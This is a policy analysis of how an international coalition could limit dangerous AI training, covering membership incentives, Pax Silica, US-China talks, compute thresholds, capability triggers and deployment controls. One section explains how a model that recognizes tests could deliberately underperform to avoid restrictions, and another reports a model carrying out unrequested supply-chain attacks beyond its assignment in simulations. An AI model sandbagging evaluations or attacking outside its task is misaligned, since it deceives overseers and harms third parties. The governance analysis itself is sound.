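For example, suppose three states share a lake. Without an agreement, two would each dump 10 units of waste a year, and the third would dump 12. Each state's loss is the square of its own reduction plus the squares of the amounts the other two dump. If only the first two cooperate, their combined loss is lowest when each dumps 5. If all three cooperate, the best limits are 3.3, 3.3 and 4. Although the third state has a looser limit, the first two cut more when it joins, because each reduction now benefits two partners instead of one.

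The third state, however, would rather stay out. Its cost is 50 if it keeps dumping 12 units while the founders cut to 5, but 86 if it joins. It will join only if the founders reward it, or penalize it for staying out, by at least 36. The founders would still gain after giving that reward, because the third state's membership lowers each founder's cost from 194 to 72.

Gilligan separates agreements whose benefits members can keep from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, from those whose benefits reach everyone, such as a cleaner lake. Protection from dangerous AI is mostly of the second type. If the coalition prevents a rogue superintelligence, a country that refused to join is as safe as the members. It can therefore avoid the burdens of membership and hope that others provide the protection. Members can withhold chips from outsiders, however, so MIRI's and Belfield's designs tie chips to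 membership, giving them the same role as the 36 units.

Different limits for different members would work less well for dangerous training, though. If the coalition let one reluctant state train larger models than the others, developers could build a dangerous system there. MIRI stresses that a single reckless project could undo the restraint of all the member states. The training limit therefore has to be much the same for everyone, which brings back the trade-off that Downs and colleagues describe. States can still differ in how much they pay, how much help they get and how soon they have to comply.

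Strict training limits need not drive away most countries at first, because few have companies that could break them. A state with no frontier developer gives up little today by joining and may gain access to chips. But if the coalition keeps lowering the limit to cover the same capability as training gets cheaper, the limit will apply to universities and medium-sized companies in many more countries. Those countries would then give up more by joining, and they are the ones the coalition now has to recruit.

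The advice to start small also has a weakness, because the states most eager to restrict AI may not be the ones that can build it. A group of cautious countries without frontier developers or chip factories could adopt very strict rules without delaying anyone. Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China for this reason, even though neither government currently wants a halt.

### What Pax Silica has asked of its members

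Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain alliance, has asked different groups of states to sign texts of different weight. According to VOA (2026), its six founding signatories in December 2025 were the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The National reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026, and listed 21 members of the alliance, including the European Union. On 15 November, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure.

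Fewer states signed the more specific text, as expected if depth trades off against breadth. But the ten signed it at what the US State Department called a founders' retreat, so some of the other countries may not have been invited. The text also commits signatories to little, and it sets no limit on what they may train or release. In the version that Tulsa Today reprinted, they define what they want to protect, call the task a shared endeavor and resolve to set up five working groups. These would cover policies that favor innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience.

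We can therefore learn very little from Pax Silica about whether strict limits would drive states away, because it has never asked its members to accept any. Members can also keep its main benefits from outsiders, such as Pax Pass, a planned scheme to speed up partner countries' AI-related shipments through Panama. By Gilligan's reasoning, states have a clear incentive to join such an alliance. A treaty against dangerous training would give them much more reason to stay out and let others bear the burden.

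The membership also has gaps at important points in the supply chain. Of the five supplier states on Belfield's list, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, did not sign either and is not on The National's list of members. Its disputed status would complicate any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could, without signing their proposed agreement, declare itself bound by it and accept inspections, as it already does under the NPT.

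Even membership on these terms can be unpopular. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against the alliance over a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Members also do not automatically get the leader's best technology. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of partner countries, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A coalition that wanted states to accept real limits would probably have to offer them more reliable access than this.

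### Recruiting China

An American-led coalition would gain the most time by recruiting China. Recruiting ten other states does not lengthen China's lag unless they help reduce its supply of chips, according to the calculation at the start of this section. But an alliance formed to restrict that supply may make China less willing to join any other arrangement.

After the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain. At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department had said it did not mean to isolate any one country.

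Belfield's scheme would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. But he thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely, because of general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the export controls, and Western fears of espionage.

Separately, Washington and Beijing are talking about AI risks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they agreed to create a channel for each government to warn the other of a serious AI incident before it grows into a security crisis. VOA reported in mid-November, citing Reuters, that the channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury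 Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also work out how to share methods of testing advanced AI systems.

The clearest result in Shenzhen was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but it rests on Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Xi appealed more broadly for coordination on safety, including keeping AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

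Reports of Trump's position differ. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He opposed global rules in Shenzhen, so he may have meant national regulations, but a coalition's common limits would be international.

Bessent said the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries. He called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The new restrictions on chips and remote access came three days before the presidents met. So for now, the United States is mainly trying to slow China down from outside.

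The talks could still help prepare a coalition that includes China. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add binding limits later, as governments have often done in arms control. A working incident channel and shared testing methods would fit that first stage. They would also give both sides some practice in exchanging sensitive information. Both would need that practice before either could trust the other to obey a limit on training.

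## Can lower compute thresholds keep up with cheaper training?

A coalition can delay access to a dangerous capability by lowering its compute threshold, but the faster training methods improve, the sooner this becomes impractical. Suppose the coalition starts by banning training runs above 10^24 operations, and a run of that size costs about $1 million. To keep banning the same capabilities three years later, it would have to ban runs costing as little as about $37,000 if efficiency improves 3x a year, or about $240 if it improves 16x a year.

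Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before it starts. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed for 30 days perform about 10^24 operations.

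In a post about its choice of compute thresholds, MIRI explains that it would rather limit capabilities directly, but that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model.

A fixed compute threshold permits more capability each year as training methods improve. If methods become 3x more efficient each year, then three years from now a legal training run of 10^24 operations will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. At 6x a year, it will achieve what takes about 2 × 10^26. For comparison, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement.

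### MIRI's limits and the reasons for them

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. For a monitored run, a developer must give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and use only training methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

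A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training models older than the agreement. This limit is meant to prevent large modifications to open models that the coalition can no longer recall.

The agreement also requires owners of any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to move it to a registered facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. This rule helps enforce the training limits, because a forbidden run on a smaller cluster would take too long to be practical.

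MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. AI companies use formulas called scaling laws to predict a large model's average error from small experiments. Scaling laws don't answer the question because they don't predict real-world abilities from that error, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same.

MIRI therefore chose a cautious limit of 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025. The gap leaves some room for better methods, including those that researchers discover in the one to two years MIRI expected it to take for the agreement to come into effect. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

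The monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. MIRI acknowledges two gambles in these figures. It is betting that 10^24 operations are too few to produce a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 operations, which anyone may use without monitoring, will remain too few even if some researchers secretly find better methods.

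### Who can change the thresholds, and in which direction

Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council.

Scher and colleagues think that requiring consensus will protect the agreement from pressure to relax its limits. But if training methods keep improving, the limits become looser in effect without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose the technical body lowers the compute ceiling after a breakthrough and one of the two governments objects. The old ceiling returns after 30 days, although it now permits more capable models than when both governments accepted it.

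An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the same ceiling. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. Member states would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban.

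The two drafts set the same ceiling, but MIRI's came about two years later, so its ceiling is less strict. If methods improved 3x a year in between, MIRI would have needed a limit of about 10^23 to ban the same capabilities as Miotti. Miotti's ban is also broader, because it covers possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them. Today it would outlaw dozens of models already in use, which MIRI's draft would allow.

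Existing laws set much higher thresholds and do not ban models that exceed them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

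A reader of MIRI's post warned that policymakers would resist a ban so far below the threshold for frontier AI in current law, and suspected that governments had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed and replied that the post was meant to supply the missing safety analysis.

The EU and California can revise their thresholds, but mainly to keep up with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without a new AI Act. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

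In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The changes take effect only if the legislature enacts them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the yearly review to "scope creep", meaning that the law could cover more and more developers as computing improves.

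Raising a compute threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only frontier developers, because they use more compute each year and a fixed threshold would soon cover companies well behind them. But a coalition that wants to control a fixed level of capability has to lower its threshold as that capability takes less compute to reach. If it copied the European or Californian procedure, it would probably raise the threshold instead. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further legislation.

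### Holding today's ceiling for three years

To keep the same capabilities under a ban, the coalition has to divide its threshold by the efficiency gain every year. If T is the starting threshold and g the yearly gain, the threshold after t years is T ÷ g^t. The following figures start from MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations and use three of the earlier estimates of g. The costs are scaled down from MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for a run of 10^24 operations, ignoring any fall in chip prices. The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

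| Yearly efficiency gain | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after three years | Cost of a run at the three-year ceiling | Time for that run on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | $37,000 | 68 days |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | $4,600 | 8 days |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 | $240 | 11 hours |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3x a year, a ceiling lowered to match would still apply only to sizable projects after three years. At 6x a year, the ceiling would by then be below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft currently only begins to require monitoring. At 16x a year, a single H100 could exceed it in just over a week.

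Another reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 operations, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence. The reader considered a limit that low very impractical to enforce and wanted a plan that never had to rely on one. If the ceiling fell 16x a year, it would come close to 10^20 operations within three years.

A treaty could lower its ceiling automatically every year unless the members agreed to stop. No single government could then block a reduction, but negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance. If they assumed that training efficiency would grow 3x a year and it actually grew 10x, the largest legal runs after three years would have 37 times as much effective compute as intended. The opposite error would make the ceiling 37 times lower than necessary and ban much harmless work.

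The technical body could correct the rate by testing newly trained models, and Scher and colleagues expect monitored runs to keep it somewhat up to date. But those runs may use only approved methods, so they would reveal little about a new technique found by a covert laboratory. The coalition would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to learn about such a technique.

### What one unregistered cluster can do

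The hardware limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^23 in a year, which is a fifth of the ceiling. After a fivefold efficiency gain, the owner of one unregistered cluster could therefore match in a year what a run at the ceiling achieves today. That gain takes about 18 months if efficiency grows 3x a year, 11 months at 6x and 7 months at 16x.

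Scher and colleagues assume faster computation, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. At that speed, 16 chips perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year and reach the ceiling in two years. They consider a run that long somewhat impractical, and MIRI adds that someone might detect it. But after a twofold efficiency gain, the same result takes one year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, that gain takes under eight months, so this safety margin could disappear before the agreement takes effect.

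This would not necessarily be a disaster. MIRI does not consider models trained with 10^24 operations and 2025 methods dangerous in the relevant sense, and it set the ceiling low to leave a buffer. The danger comes if efficiency keeps improving after the buffer is gone. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could achieve in a year what takes at least 5 × 10^24 operations today, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 needed.

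To prevent this, the coalition would have to lower the hardware limit as fast as the ceiling falls. At 3x a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and 0.6 after three. According to MIRI, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so 0.6 H100s would equal about two to six home computers. At 6x, the limit would fall below the capacity of one home computer within three years, and at 16x within two.

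Even a very low hardware limit could fail if developers learned to train one large model across many small, legal clusters. Barnett describes this as one of the main ways to evade such a regime. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general-purpose training much cheaper. If that restriction held efficiency gains to 1.5x a year, the training compute limit would have to fall only to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in three years.

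### What each reduction costs

As the hardware limit falls, inspectors have to find more sites, and smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect little trouble finding data centers with 100,000 H100s, and probably not much with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 H100s partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, but they say the coalition might have to reduce it to eight. MIRI's post concedes that inspectors probably cannot monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

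Governments have little experience overseeing computing clusters as small as MIRI's limit. A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. That threshold was more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Checking what people do with the chips is also hard. According to Ansari, governments with compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. In cooperative data centers, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested whether it would still work if the operator disguised the training.

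Chips that count their own operations might solve part of this problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. Over those five and a half to eight years, a gain of 3x a year would lower the necessary ceiling to between about 2 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^20. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that once the technology exists, engineers could retrofit chips within one or two years, provided the authorities already know where the chips are.

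Lower thresholds also affect more harmless work. If training efficiency tripled each year and the coalition lowered its monitoring threshold at the same rate as its ceiling, the monitoring threshold would fall to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP after three years. One H100 can do that much computation in 11 or 12 days. A graduate student training a small model could then need to open the code and data to inspectors and get approval from two governments. The draft agreement allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, but someone has to define each category and check that applicants belong in it.

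Cheaper chips would bring more owners under the hardware rule even if the limit stayed at 16 H100s. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, as it has in the past, a cluster of that capacity would cost about $125,000 in 2029 instead of $500,000. Many more universities and ordinary companies could then afford one. The coalition would also have to persuade their home countries to join, and those countries have more to lose from joining as the limits reach their universities and companies.

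### Does compute measure risk well enough?

The calculations so far assume that a model's compute is a reasonable guide to how dangerous it is. Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, disputes this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones because their developers have better data and methods. For example, Llama 3 8B (2024) does better on standard tests than Falcon 180B (2023), although training it took only about a fifth of the compute.

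Training compute also leaves out improvements that developers make after training. A reasoning model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer, but the training count excludes that extra computation. Risk also differs between fields. The revoked US order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The law firm Cravath (2026) also warns that more efficient designs could make FLOP-based definitions less relevant to regulators' goals.

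Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but recommend it as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before training and because a threshold exempts the great majority of developers, who use far less compute. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests of their abilities, and regulators would decide on precautions from those results rather than from compute.

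This is a good answer to Hooker when the filter catches a harmless model. Under European or Californian law, the model's developer must complete extra assessments and reports but may still release it. The answer is less convincing when a dangerous model needs little compute, because regulators may never examine a model below the threshold. As training gets cheaper, developers can build more such models.

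Hooker suggests thresholds that change with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Such thresholds would help regulators follow the frontier. But if models keep getting larger, the thresholds would rise, while the compute needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability would fall every year.

Under MIRI's ban, a developer without an exemption cannot exceed 10^24 operations even by showing that a particular model is safe, so the ban is not a first filter in Heim and Koessler's sense. MIRI accepts this restriction because it fears that testing a superintelligence after training would be too late. For less extreme dangers, regulators can use a second test besides compute. The EU already lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, and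 a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such a model.

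## What changes if controls attach to capabilities or deployment instead of training?

A coalition that controls models by what they can do, or by who may use them, doesn't have to revise a compute threshold every time training gets cheaper. But these controls take effect later than a compute threshold, which can stop a developer before a dangerous model exists. Capability tests and user restrictions apply to a finished model, which someone could already have copied, stolen or published.

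### How a capability trigger works

Suppose a coalition wants to keep AI from helping novices make a known pathogen. Its technical body defines that ability as a danger line and designs a test for it, such as whether untrained people using the model can plan the work as well as a biologist. Before releasing each new model, developers submit a version for testing without the safeguards that normally block such requests, because an attacker may find a way around them. If the model crosses the line, the developer takes on duties, which might include guarding the parameters against theft, keeping the model from the public or stopping its development.

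The authority therefore has to know that a model exists and be able to examine it. Ansari gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate: large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, so inspectors can detect them; governments can withhold advanced chips; and operations can be counted. A trained model is a file, so it may go unnoticed if its developer doesn't disclose it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers agree. A recent US executive order asks companies to voluntarily share models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other partners get them (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*).

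A control triggered by a model's capabilities usually takes effect after training, although inspectors could apply it earlier by testing the intermediate versions that developers save during a long run. It applies to the developer of any model that crosses the capability threshold, however small the model is.

The main argument for triggers is that they depend on what a model can do, not on how much computation trained it. The developer of a large weather-forecasting model would need an exemption from a ceiling of 10^24 operations, but under a trigger it could continue once the model passed a test. The test would also catch a dangerous biological model trained with fewer than 10^22 operations, which the thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement would miss.

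A danger line defined by an ability stays fixed as training gets cheaper, but more developers can reach it. If a model with the forbidden ability costs $100 million to train today, it will cost $3.7 million in three years at an efficiency gain of 3x a year, and about $24,000 at 16x. An authority that starts by testing a few large companies would end up looking for thousands of possible developers. A capability trigger saves the coalition from arguing every year over a compute threshold, but the coalition would still have to carry out the search that Toner warned about. Heim and Koessler's proposal to test only models above a compute threshold would shorten that search, but it would again miss small dangerous models.

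Choosing the threshold is also hard. Barnett points out that researchers cannot yet translate test scores into levels of risk, and that standard tests often miss important abilities. He also counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a harmful one or use it to speed up the development of one, which a test of its current abilities would not reveal. A cautious authority would have to set the threshold well below the ability it fears, and some harmless models would cross it.

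### When a model recognizes the test

A trigger also depends on the model showing its full ability during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

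A model's ability to recognize tests makes its scores misleading only if training has also taught it to do worse when a high score would lead to restrictions. Suppose a model can complete 90% of a set of dangerous tasks, and restrictions apply at 50%. If it recognizes four fifths of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails those, it scores 18% and avoids the restrictions. Compute thresholds don't have this weakness, because a model can't influence how many operations its developer used to train it.

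Testers can disguise test tasks as ordinary work. They can also train the model briefly on the dangerous task, which may bring out an ability it did not show in testing, and watch how people use it after release. But developers don't always have a reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, because a high score costs them money. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring it out.

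### How a deployment control works

A deployment control sets conditions on what people do with a trained model but does not restrict training. The authority can require a developer to sell access only to customers it has vetted, license the data centers that run the model, require permission to export the model or provide access to it abroad, or forbid the developer from publishing the model's parameters.

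A control on deployment takes effect when someone tries to use, host, export or publish a model, and a government can impose it within hours. It applies to cloud companies and customers as well as developers. To enforce it, the authority needs to know who is behind each account, where the copies of the model's parameters are and which data centers run them.

When training gets cheaper, a control on a particular model still applies to that model, but someone outside the coalition will train an equivalent sooner. After that, the control no longer keeps the capability out of reach. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months.

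| | Capability trigger | Deployment control | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must see | The model, without its safeguards | Customers, hosts and copies of the parameters | Chips and what they are computing |
| When the rule takes effect | After training, or during it if inspectors test intermediate versions | When someone uses, hosts, exports or publishes the model | Before training starts |
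| Whom it binds | Developers whose models cross the danger line | Developers, data centers and customers | Developers who plan large training runs |
| How it ages as training gets cheaper | The line stays put, but more developers can reach it | The rule still holds for that model, but outsiders train equivalents sooner | It permits more capable models each year unless the coalition lowers it |

### OpenAI's trigger for GPT-6 Astra

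In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets its own safeguard requirements according to a model's capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model counts as Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

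On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at that level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full abilities, according to Axios.

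The trigger had an effect before release, earlier than critics of such rules might expect. But it bound only OpenAI, which had set the danger threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it. It also did not prevent anyone from finishing the model.

AISI's tests give an idea of how much now depends on the restrictions. AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victim through software the victim trusts) on targets outside its assignment. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, The Next Web reported in September. The filters are separate from the model's parameters, so a thief who copied the parameters could run Astra without the filters.

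### The June directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a deployment control when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 went to selected users with some of the safeguards lifted. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

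Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult because many reach a model through other software. A request from an American firm's internal tool may come from a foreign employee, and answering it can count as an export.

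Anthropic received no specific written reasons for the order. It understood that officials had learned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work and that defenders rely on it every day. If that is right, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without keeping the ability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond when Gold asked for comment.

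The suspension lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026).

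So an emergency order became something close to a system for approving releases. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

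The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a model in an afternoon if one company runs it on servers under its control. But the order is a seriously flawed template for a coalition because it judged users by nationality, and so treated a security researcher in an allied country like a hacker in a hostile one. A coalition that wants its members to trust one another would have to vet users individually, which takes longer than an afternoon to prepare.

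### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips, announced on 15 November and in force since 19 November, governs computing power, so it affects training as well as deployment. But it works through the companies that host AI systems, and a control on hosting would have to do the same.

Earlier rules required a license to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever those companies operated, but did not settle whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data center. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies based elsewhere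 if their ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit equals roughly 750 H100s.

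Suppliers have to find out who the end users are. If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier counts as knowing of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train or provide models on a Chinese company's behalf. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data center needs permission if it later starts using chips it already has for restricted customers. Data centers that were serving such customers before the rule was published have 90 days to get a license.

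Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt. To apply this exemption, a host must know both who its customer is and what the customer's chips are being used for. Ansari notes that export controls by themselves do not let governments verify how buyers use chips after the sale.

Although the rule applies to customers, it contains a compute threshold, which will become less effective as training methods improve. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s perform 10^24 operations in 39 days, and in about four months they could match the training run of DeepSeek-V3. If methods improve 3x a year, the same rented chips will need only 39 days to match it a year from now. A company may also be able to stay below the limit by using several unlinked data centers, because the rule adds up capacity only within one site or across linked sites. Ansari describes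 this as a general weakness of customer checks, since a buyer turned away by one provider can split the work among others.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

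The rule may also make recruitment harder. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Commerce also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. This pressure may work, and it gives Washington information it could not otherwise get. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

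### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a deployment control in published law that covers 27 countries. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when it suspects a systemic risk, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

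This combines a test with a restriction, and it applies to American and Chinese providers that sell in Europe. A coalition could copy much of it. However, the Commission's authority covers only the European market, so a provider that withdraws from Europe may go on training the model, running it and selling it elsewhere. Europeans would remain exposed to whatever its foreign users do with it.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it

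Barnett objects that controlling only finished models means giving up controls on training, when developers are easiest to stop. Inspectors have a good chance of finding the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that trained a frontier model, but not the few that can run it. He estimates that the parameters of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's draft agreement, the strictest proposed treaty, lets anyone keep a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s without registering it, so a copy of a dangerous model could run on unregistered hardware.

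Barnett argues that once such a model exists, the coalition has to monitor inference (running models) as well as training. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden work such as weapons development, or confirm that chips run only approved models. They would also have to bring small clusters into monitored facilities. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that not training the model would be much easier.

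Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove the deletion to a rival. Suppose an American company trains a model that both Washington and Beijing consider too dangerous, and agrees to destroy it. Ordinary training has already put copies of the parameters on many chips and saved intermediate versions. An employee could have taken one of these out months ago, so Chinese inspectors who found nothing would still not know whether a copy existed. Even tamper-proof logs would not settle the matter, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and the developer is best placed to do this.

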